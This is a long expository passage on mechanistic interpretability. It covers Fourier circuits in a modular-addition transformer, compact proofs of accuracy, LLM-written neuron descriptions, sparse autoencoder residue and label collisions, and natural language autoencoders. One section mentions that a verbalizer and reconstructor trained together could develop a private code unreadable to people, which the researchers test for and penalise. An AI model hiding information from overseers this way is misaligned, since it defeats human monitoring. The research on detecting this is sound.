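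Addition modulo a prime number p keeps only the remainder after division by p. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113. They trained it on the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs, and it learned to answer almost all of the rest correctly.

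The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind current language models. It has about 227,000 weights, calculated from the dimensions in the paper. An attention stage combines information from the two input positions, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

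Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a given pair a and b, the method has four steps.

1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, called the frequency, which fixes how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 go round the circle.
2. It multiplies these values and combines the products to obtain the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

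cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. It adds up these values for several frequencies, and the answer with the largest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the answer with the highest score is the correct remainder.

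With p = 7 and k = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975 for the sum. This is the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps round the circle, which is the position of the number 2. The table shows the scores of all seven answers and what a second frequency adds.

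| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency the correct answer leads by 0.38, and with two it leads by 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for larger primes. For p = 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. But a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores lower at others, so it falls behind when the scores are added. The network relied on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

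Several tests support this account. The sum of five cosines in step 4, with a fitted multiplier for each, reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error measure that training minimises, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The remaining activity therefore doesn't seem to help the network add, although a complete account of the network's exact scores would have to include it.

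These results come close to what Davies asked for. Each frequency is a common cause that contributes to the answers for all pairs, and researchers can interfere with it and observe the damage. They can also describe it in trigonometric terms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states the method in a single sentence, as mapping the inputs onto rotations and composing them.

The network is therefore a counterexample to the principle behind Cheng's argument. Its weights are as continuous as a language model's, training adjusted them together, and every score depends on hundreds of neurons at once, yet a paragraph can state its method. Cheng might reply that modular addition had a short rule before anyone trained a network on it, whereas the abilities he values have no such rule. This is a reasonable worry, but it makes the kind of task the obstacle, rather than continuous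 coupling. Arithmetic has harder cases too. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that other modular operations will be difficult to analyze exactly, because some have no known algorithm in the form of a formula.

### What the paragraph omits

A reader who knew only that the network adds modulo 113 could predict almost all its answers, so the recovered share would be close to 1 for answers alone. The reader still wouldn't know how the network adds, and other networks produce the same answers differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which the number of frequencies varied between networks, and in which changes to the training settings led to different circuits. Language models have their own methods for adding two numbers, and a later section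 compares one of these methods with the model's description of it.

The four steps also leave out how the network carries out step 2. That step requires multiplication, but the network's neurons only pass weighted sums through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the algorithm as "completely understandable", which is fair for the algorithm itself but overstates how well the network is understood.

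*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this layer in a related network, which added modulo 59 and gave both inputs equal attention. Networks of this sort use a variant that researchers call the pizza algorithm. They first average the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite, so the neurons have to double the angle.

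They do so by approximating an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron has its own angle φ. It computes ReLU of the cosine of the half-sum angle plus φ, and its effect on the score of answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread angles, their total would be

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score from step 3. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so each contributes one rectangle to an approximate area. Yip and colleagues measured the error of this approximation at 3 to 5% for the network's four main frequencies. Their finding turns hundreds of seemingly arbitrary weights into an idea that fits in a sentence, that the neurons measure an area with rectangles.

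Even this description, though true of the main mechanism, left out a small part that compensates for a flaw in it. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and has almost no direction. Someone who knew only the pizza algorithm would therefore expect the network to barely distinguish the correct answer from the others for such pairs. But a formula that includes this weakness accounts for 86% of the variation in the network's scores, while a formula without it accounts for 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a faint second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one, which supports the correct answer for exactly those pairs.

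Researchers have studied the network's method for more than three years, even though it can be stated in one sentence. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how a trained network uses such features to add precisely and why training reliably produces them, and it offers a mathematical answer for two-layer networks.

### What a short explanation can guarantee

An explanation can match a network on every tested input and still fail on others. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a network's accuracy they could prove by using an understanding of how it works. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy is at least the calculated figure. Running the network on every possible input always gives the exact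 accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes the most work. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation that still guarantees a high accuracy.

Their networks had a different task, which was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks did this by attending more to larger numbers, roughly 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and copying what they attended to. The 151 networks they trained averaged 99.92% accuracy on the 16.8 million possible inputs.

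One shorter proof uses the structure of the attention stage to show that if a network gives the right answer for certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right for the more complicated sequences that mix them. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They replace a large table of attention values with a simple approximation and assume the worst case for everything it leaves out.

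| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free numbers left unexplained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same without one refinement | 2.1 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The paper rounds its figures for operations and free numbers to powers of two. Checking only the simple sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by fewer than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Some shorter proofs guaranteed practically nothing. Proofs of the same length also gave weaker guarantees for networks that the simplified description explained less faithfully.

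Gross and colleagues trace much of the lost accuracy to what they call structureless noise. The parts of the network that an explanation leaves out may do little harm in practice, because their errors are small and do not build up. But a proof has to include a reason why they don't, or else assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with the rectangles. Their approximation was off by 3 to 5%, but the quick proof could guarantee only an error below 48 to 70%, because they had no fast way to calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to accumulate. If they are right, there is a fact about even a very small network that nobody can state briefly.

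These guarantees measure something different from recovered shares. "It outputs the largest number" would let a reader predict the answer 99.92% of the time, but the best of the shorter proofs guarantees only 70%. A proof must account with certainty for every input, including rare ones that barely affect an average. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out that the program that checks a compact proof receives the network's weights as well as the explanation, while the readers elsewhere in this report have only the text. The explanation shortens the check but does not replace the network.

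Later work has extended the method, but not to large models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the 2024 study found that a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee at the same proof length. People had to write all these proofs by hand. The 2026 paper describes how to build one automatically with a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the activations of several layers into one shared set of features. This approach gave useful guarantees only for single layers of neurons, not for a full model.

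Its measurements of coupling bear on Cheng's argument. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total input from all features. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart raised this share to 60%, and the features still reproduced the activations almost as well. The share reached 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. Coupling therefore depends partly on how researchers divide the activations into features, but this training did not eliminate it.

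### Whether a short enough text exists

A table of the addition network's 12,769 answers describes its behaviour completely and exactly, without trigonometry. At 500 numbers to a page, the table fills 26 pages and the weights about 450. The table doesn't show how the network finds an answer or what would happen if someone removed a frequency. The printed weights determine both, but they would be as hard to learn from as ResNet's.

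Any model on a computer has a complete description of this kind, because each weight is a finite string of digits. Cheng compares explaining a continuous process in discrete terms to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, which can get ever smaller but never become the painting. The comparison fails for a digital network because the network is already discrete. Cheng accepts that a thick enough manual could in theory list every case of Cook Ding's skill, but calls this impossible in practice. That is a claim about length, close to the explanation by Collins that he rejects. So for anything stored as finite strings of digits, the open question is whether there is a description short enough to use.

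Most possible tables of answers have no short description. A table that gives one of 113 answers for each of 12,769 pairs can be filled in 113^12,769 ways, a number with more than 26,000 digits. There are 30^1,000 texts of a thousand characters using an alphabet of 30, a number with fewer than 1,500 digits. Each text can describe at most one table, so almost none of the possible tables has a description that short. Most would need around 18,000 characters, about as many as listing the answers in the most economical code. Addition modulo 113 is one of the rare exceptions. The calculation doesn't show how rare such exceptions are among trained networks, because training does not pick tables at random.

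During the first 1,400 passes through its training data, the addition network memorised the examples and did not use the frequencies it later relied on. An accurate explanation at that point might have been little more than a list of the roughly 3,800 pairs it had seen. It then gradually developed the circular method, and by about pass 14,000 it had discarded what it had memorised. Researchers call this delayed improvement on new examples grokking. In these experiments it occurred only when training also constrained the network, for example by shrinking its weights. Whether a network of a given size has a short explanation can therefore depend on what training has led it to do.

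Cheng also cites a theorem from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which he summarises as showing that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. That fits the proofs by Gross and colleagues, where brevity reduced accuracy. But the theorem, as he states it, does not establish how many inputs a short explanation gets wrong or how much those inputs matter. A later section discusses the related view that a complete text about a large model would resemble its weights.

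### Knowing how

Some philosophers would say that this discussion concerns the wrong thing, because a skill is not a collection of statements. Gilbert Ryle defended this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A person can know every rule of good chess and still play badly. Ryle also argued that treating skill as knowledge of rules leads to an infinite regress. If acting intelligently meant first considering a rule, then considering that rule, which can also be done well or badly, would require a further rule, and so on, and nobody would ever begin to act.

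Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, that a certain way of moving is a way for them to ride. The regress does not arise, because people can act on a fact without first considering it, as when someone opens a door knowing that turning the knob will open it. Stanley and Williamson recognised that a person could watch a cyclist, be told truly "that is a way for you to ride", and still fall off. So they added that the rider must grasp the fact in a practical way, one tied to being able to act on it. Critics reply that this brings back the ability Ryle had in mind.

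The two sides disagree about what a skill is, but neither view implies that reading true statements is enough to acquire one. In the simulated sugar factory, participants were given the exact solution in one sentence and achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Ryle could say that they had the fact but lacked the skill, while Stanley and Williamson could say that they did not yet grasp the fact in a practical way. Their disagreement does not affect the recovered share, which measures what readers can do after reading.

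A computer, by contrast, could acquire the network's skill if a clerk typed in the 450 pages of weights and the instructions for running them. The computer would then add modulo 113 almost perfectly, though the clerk might never notice that it was adding.

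## Written descriptions of single neurons and features

The addition network has 512 neurons, and a short formula fits most of them. Nobody has such formulas for the neurons of a language model, and there are too many for people to study one at a time. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4, a much larger model, write a short description of every one, then measured how well each description predicted its neuron's activations.

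### Writing a description and testing it

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which has four steps.

1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 texts while a program records the neuron's activation at every token.
2. GPT-4 receives texts from the 20 that activate the neuron most, along with the activations, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
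3. Another copy of GPT-4 receives the description and some texts, but no activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The copy of GPT-4 in step 3 is the reader, and the correlation is the description's score. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The square of the score is the fraction of the neuron's variation that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Most neurons are inactive on most texts, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. The researchers therefore also tested descriptions on a mix of texts that strongly activated the neuron and randomly chosen texts.

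According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but "the vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for the tenth layer, a correlation that corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Scores were even lower in later layers and fell sharply in larger models.

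People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so part of the loss came from GPT-4's limits as a describer. OpenAI also suggests that some neurons may be too complicated for a short description, or may respond to a concept that people have no word for. A low score alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

A correlation also leaves out how much the neuron's activation matters to the rest of the model. Bills and colleagues had a stricter measure for this, the ablation score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved:

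ablation score = 1 − D_text / D_mean

D_text is the average change in the probabilities when the predictions replace the real activations. D_mean is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. Comparing the two gives the recovered share for a reader who starts out always guessing the mean. This share takes a lot of compute to calculate, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

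Predicting a number for every token is hard, and later methods give the language model easier tasks. In detection, which the research group EleutherAI offers as an alternative, the model only has to decide whether a whole text contains the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether highlighted words should activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, uses a fuzzing score based on activating texts sampled from several levels of activation, not just the highest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended automatic description from neurons to features, which have largely replaced neurons as the target of description.

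### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to thunderstorms and moderately to traffic jams. A describer who sees only the texts that activate it most strongly would write "thunderstorms". The table gives invented activations for 10,000 texts.

| Subject of the text | Number of texts | Actual activation | Activation predicted from "thunderstorms" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
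| Thunderstorms | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Traffic jams | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Anything else | 9,790 | 0 | 0 |

The description covers only 10 of the 210 texts that activate the neuron, or about 5%. But it would usually get a perfect score on a test of five of the strongest texts and five random ones, because there is a 90% chance that none of the random texts is about traffic jams. Across all 10,000 texts, the correlation is 0.45. The describer left out traffic jams because it had no access to the texts that would have shown they mattered, not because it lacked a word for them.

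In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off neurons in a ResNet image classifier one at a time and measured how much the classifier's performance on each image changed. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most, 100 out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The total counts both improvements and declines in performance without letting them cancel, so some of it may be incidental. But a description based on only the top 100 images clearly leaves most of a neuron's effect unexamined.

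Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". They fit this sum to the neuron's whole range of activations. When they replaced real activations with predicted ones, the weighted sums had ablation scores more than three times as high as those of existing descriptions.

Descriptions can also be too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts. A reader given the description "the word stop" will predict an activation every time the word appears, and these predictions can still correlate highly with the actual activations. Huang and colleagues show why with a neuron that responds to "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but random text rarely contains "2001", so the usual test would almost never reveal the mistake.

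They therefore built a test for both kinds of error and applied it to 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The description's precision is the fraction of these that activated the neuron. The researchers also collected sentences that activated the neuron, and the description's recall is the fraction of these that fitted it. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons stayed inactive for about a third of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and half of what activated them did not fit the descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

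The test counts any activation above zero, so a description that covers only strong responses loses recall for every weak one it misses. Vague wording may also cause some of the errors, since more than 30% of all the GPT-4 descriptions contain "related to". Another description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader cannot tell whether it includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English for such explanations.

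Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron may not reveal what the neuron does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that responds to full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one input to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their activations from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

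For most concepts, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers no more often than neurons chosen at random, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Groups of neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons on this measure produced 80% of the effect. Because the descriptions failed to pick out these neurons, the poor results can't be blamed entirely on the choice of neurons as the unit, although the researchers found no single neuron that could change an answer in this way.

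### Several descriptions for one neuron

A neuron that responds to unrelated things, like the one for snow and dogs, is polysemantic. A single phrase describing it will either leave out some of its responses or be so general that it covers many inputs that don't activate the neuron. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look for the separate parts in the neuron's weights, without running the model on any text.

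Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w, the list of weights through which the neuron reads its input or writes its output. Multiplying such a vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token gives every token in the vocabulary a score z. If the vector stands for one clear concept, a few related tokens should score far from the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

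Here μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme scores a large weight, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. The method rotates w towards a direction with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for turning too far from the original w. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments. Each direction it finds is a vocabulary channel, and a language model writes a description of it.

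The channels seem to correspond to real parts of a neuron's behaviour. The researchers identified the channel that best matched a given text. When they removed that channel from the neuron's weights, the neuron's activation on the text dropped towards zero. Removing a different channel left the activation almost unchanged.

To see how much of a neuron the channels cover, the researchers took 100 of the 1,000 texts that activated it most and found the best-matching channel for each. They then showed a language model the text with five descriptions, one of that channel and four of channels from other neurons, and asked it to pick the one that best explained why the neuron was active. Across four combinations of model and layer, it chose correctly for 49 to 60% of texts, and for more than half in three of the four. Guessing would give 20%, so the recovered share is between 0.36 and 0.50. Features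 from sparse autoencoders, explained in the next part, reached 36 to 49% in the same test.

This is one of the few direct tests of completeness for neuron descriptions, but it makes the task easier than it would be with only the text. The researchers used the model's own activations to select the right channel for each input, whereas a reader with a list of 50 descriptions would have to work out which one applied and how strongly. The four alternatives also came from other neurons, so a vague description could still be the best of the five.

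The test also covers a very small part of the neuron's range. The 1,000 strongest texts came from a collection of two million tokens, so they represent about one position in 2,000. The test does not measure how well the channels explain the moderate and weak activations that make up the rest. It also does not cover the neuron's output, because all of a neuron's output channels act at once and a single text cannot be assigned to one of them.

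Another comparison included texts slightly further down the activation ranking. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared them with ones that Choi and colleagues (2024) had generated from the most strongly activating texts and then selected by simulation. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a language model preferred the channel-based descriptions 63 to 69% of the time. Both descriptions could still be poor, so this preference doesn't measure completeness. But the advantage was largest in this range, as one would expect if the most strongly activating texts are a poor guide to moderate responses.

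### Dictionaries of features and their residue

Neurons may be an awkward unit to describe. Bills and colleagues took random directions in the tenth layer and repeatedly adjusted them to make their descriptions more accurate. The average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But a direction that is easy to describe may carry little of what the model has learned. A useful set of features also has to account for the activations as a whole.

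Sparse autoencoders address this. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, explain the problem they are meant to solve. A language model can represent more features than there are numbers in its activations, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in several. Researchers call this superposition. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into another form. In a sparse autoencoder that form is a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero for any given input. It represents an activation as

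activation = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m + e

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is the same for every input. The remainder e is the residue, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training reduces

‖e‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

over many activations. The first term is the squared length of the residue. The second favours using few features at a time, and λ sets how much that matters. The full set of directions is known as a dictionary, and modern ones have between 100,000 and 10 million features.

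Describing each feature in such a dictionary in words does not fully explain the model, for two reasons. The descriptions omit the residue that the features don't capture, even if every feature is described perfectly. Replacing a feature's direction and strength with a phrase also loses information.

The residue was substantial in early work on large models. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the residue, so it was not just noise. They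 also found that larger dictionaries mostly struggled with the same texts as smaller ones. This suggests that adding features will not, by itself, recover everything that is missing.

A dictionary can leave little unexplained when the task is narrow. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a dictionary on GPT-2 small's activations as the model completed sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The dictionary accounted for 99.7% of the variation in those activations (the next section defines this measure). But the sentences all followed the same pattern and used 16 names, so there was much less to reconstruct than in ordinary text.

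Munigety then picked out fifteen features that each responded to a particular name. Together they accounted for only 31% of the variation, even though they would be the obvious ones to mention in an explanation of how the model chooses a name. The model still chose the right name in 98% of the test sentences when all fifteen were removed. Removing one did reduce the model's preference for its name, so the features affected the answers, but the model evidently had other ways of getting them right. An explanation that lists only the features with the clearest labels can therefore omit most of what the dictionary has captured.

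### From a feature to its label

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how much information is lost in the label itself by reanalysing 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

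The loss can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, or 70% of that. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among roughly seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The labels averaged only three words, but the experts could have written more. Their notes on features labelled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing or several languages. The labels lost this detail mainly because they were so short. The 70% figure is also specific to this collection, which contains many closely related grammatical features. Many features that shared a label were in different layers, so a reader who also knew the layer would have fewer candidates to choose from.

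The usual scores cannot detect this problem, because a description such as "plural nouns" may predict very well when a given feature is active and work equally well for a hundred others. McCann proposes giving the reader two texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature, and asking which fits the description. A label equally true of both features would score about 50%. He has not yet run this test.

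A good score is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. McCann cites work by Heap and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. The descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models.

More recent methods train a model to describe a feature directly from its direction. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) insert the direction into a language model's activations and have the model write several candidate descriptions. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate. The researchers then train the first model to prefer candidates whose texts activate the feature more strongly.

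In one of their examples, Neuronpedia's default label for a feature referred to "coding syntax" and web development, but a text about an HTML template, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature at all. The new description named the Dart programming language and some of its components. A text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a previous recorded high of 80.6 for that feature.

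In tests on two layers from each of three language models, 27 to 58% of texts written from the new descriptions activated the intended feature, compared with 16 to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Much of that difference may be because a small model wrote the default labels, since labels by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19 to 56%. The training also rewards a description for its single most effective text, so a description can do well by naming one reliable trigger, even if it omits the feature's weaker responses.

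SAEVerbalizer takes a similar approach but learns from existing labels. Descriptions from the largest model that Meng, Guo and colleagues trained agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of features in three test sets. They had filtered the test sets to keep features with good labels, so agreement could be lower for an average feature. Agreement is also not the same as accuracy. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new one was "forever", the word on which the feature was always most active.

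The trained model can also describe more than one feature at a time. When the researchers inserted the directions for "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes" together, it produced "deadlines and exhaustion".

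## Turning an activation into text and back

A dictionary of features breaks an activation into separately labelled parts and leaves a residue that no label covers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one language model to describe a whole activation in four or five short passages of English, and a second model to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that ordinary text replaces the list of feature strengths. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related system at about the same time.

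### A verbalizer and a reconstructor

The activations come from a target model, whose weights stay fixed. The researchers took activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through each of three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). They scaled every activation to a length of 1, so an NLA deals only with the activation's direction.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains one placeholder token. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers replace the placeholder's list with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

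The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a final linear step turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target writes nonsense, because the target was never trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to produce each list from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 was given only the passages, so its lists are guesses about what another model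 might be computing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Training then continues with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high score. Each round has three steps.

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a guess, and a program measures the squared distance between the guess and the original.
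3. The program adjusts the verbalizer so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors on the same descriptions.

Nothing in these steps favours readable English, or even text about the right subject. Two models that train together could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's score:

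score = −log(error) − β × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it measures how far the verbalizer's distribution over words has moved since the warm start, and β sets the weight of this term. The warm start also helps keep the text readable. In early runs without it, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

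### The fraction of variance explained

Over many activations, the reconstruction error is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is an activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's guess. To show whether an error is large, the researchers compare it with the error of a system that ignores the text and always gives the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

V = average of ‖h − h̄‖²

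FVE = 1 − L / V

Always guessing the average activation gives an error of V, and a perfect reconstruction gives an error of 0. The FVE is the fraction of V that the reconstructor eliminates by using the text. If V is 1.0 and the reconstructor's error L is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so an error of 0.3 means that the guess and the original point about 32 degrees apart.

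NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

A high FVE would mean little if the two models were using a code that people cannot read. To test for this, the researchers measured the FVE again after paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. At least one of these changes would have broken a code based on particular words or their order, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

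Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. One uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark that is always beside the correct answer or always beside a wrong one, and the description should reveal which. Scores rose during training on all five tests for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, although reinforcement learning roughly doubles the FVE. Most of what that test measures was already in the text after the warm start.

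Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. A language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that the descriptions convey known contents of an activation, but not that a reader learns anything from them that the input would not have revealed.

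### False claims in useful descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, fluent statements that nothing in the system or its input supports. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention. For a two-line poem about a carrot, another description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the poem.

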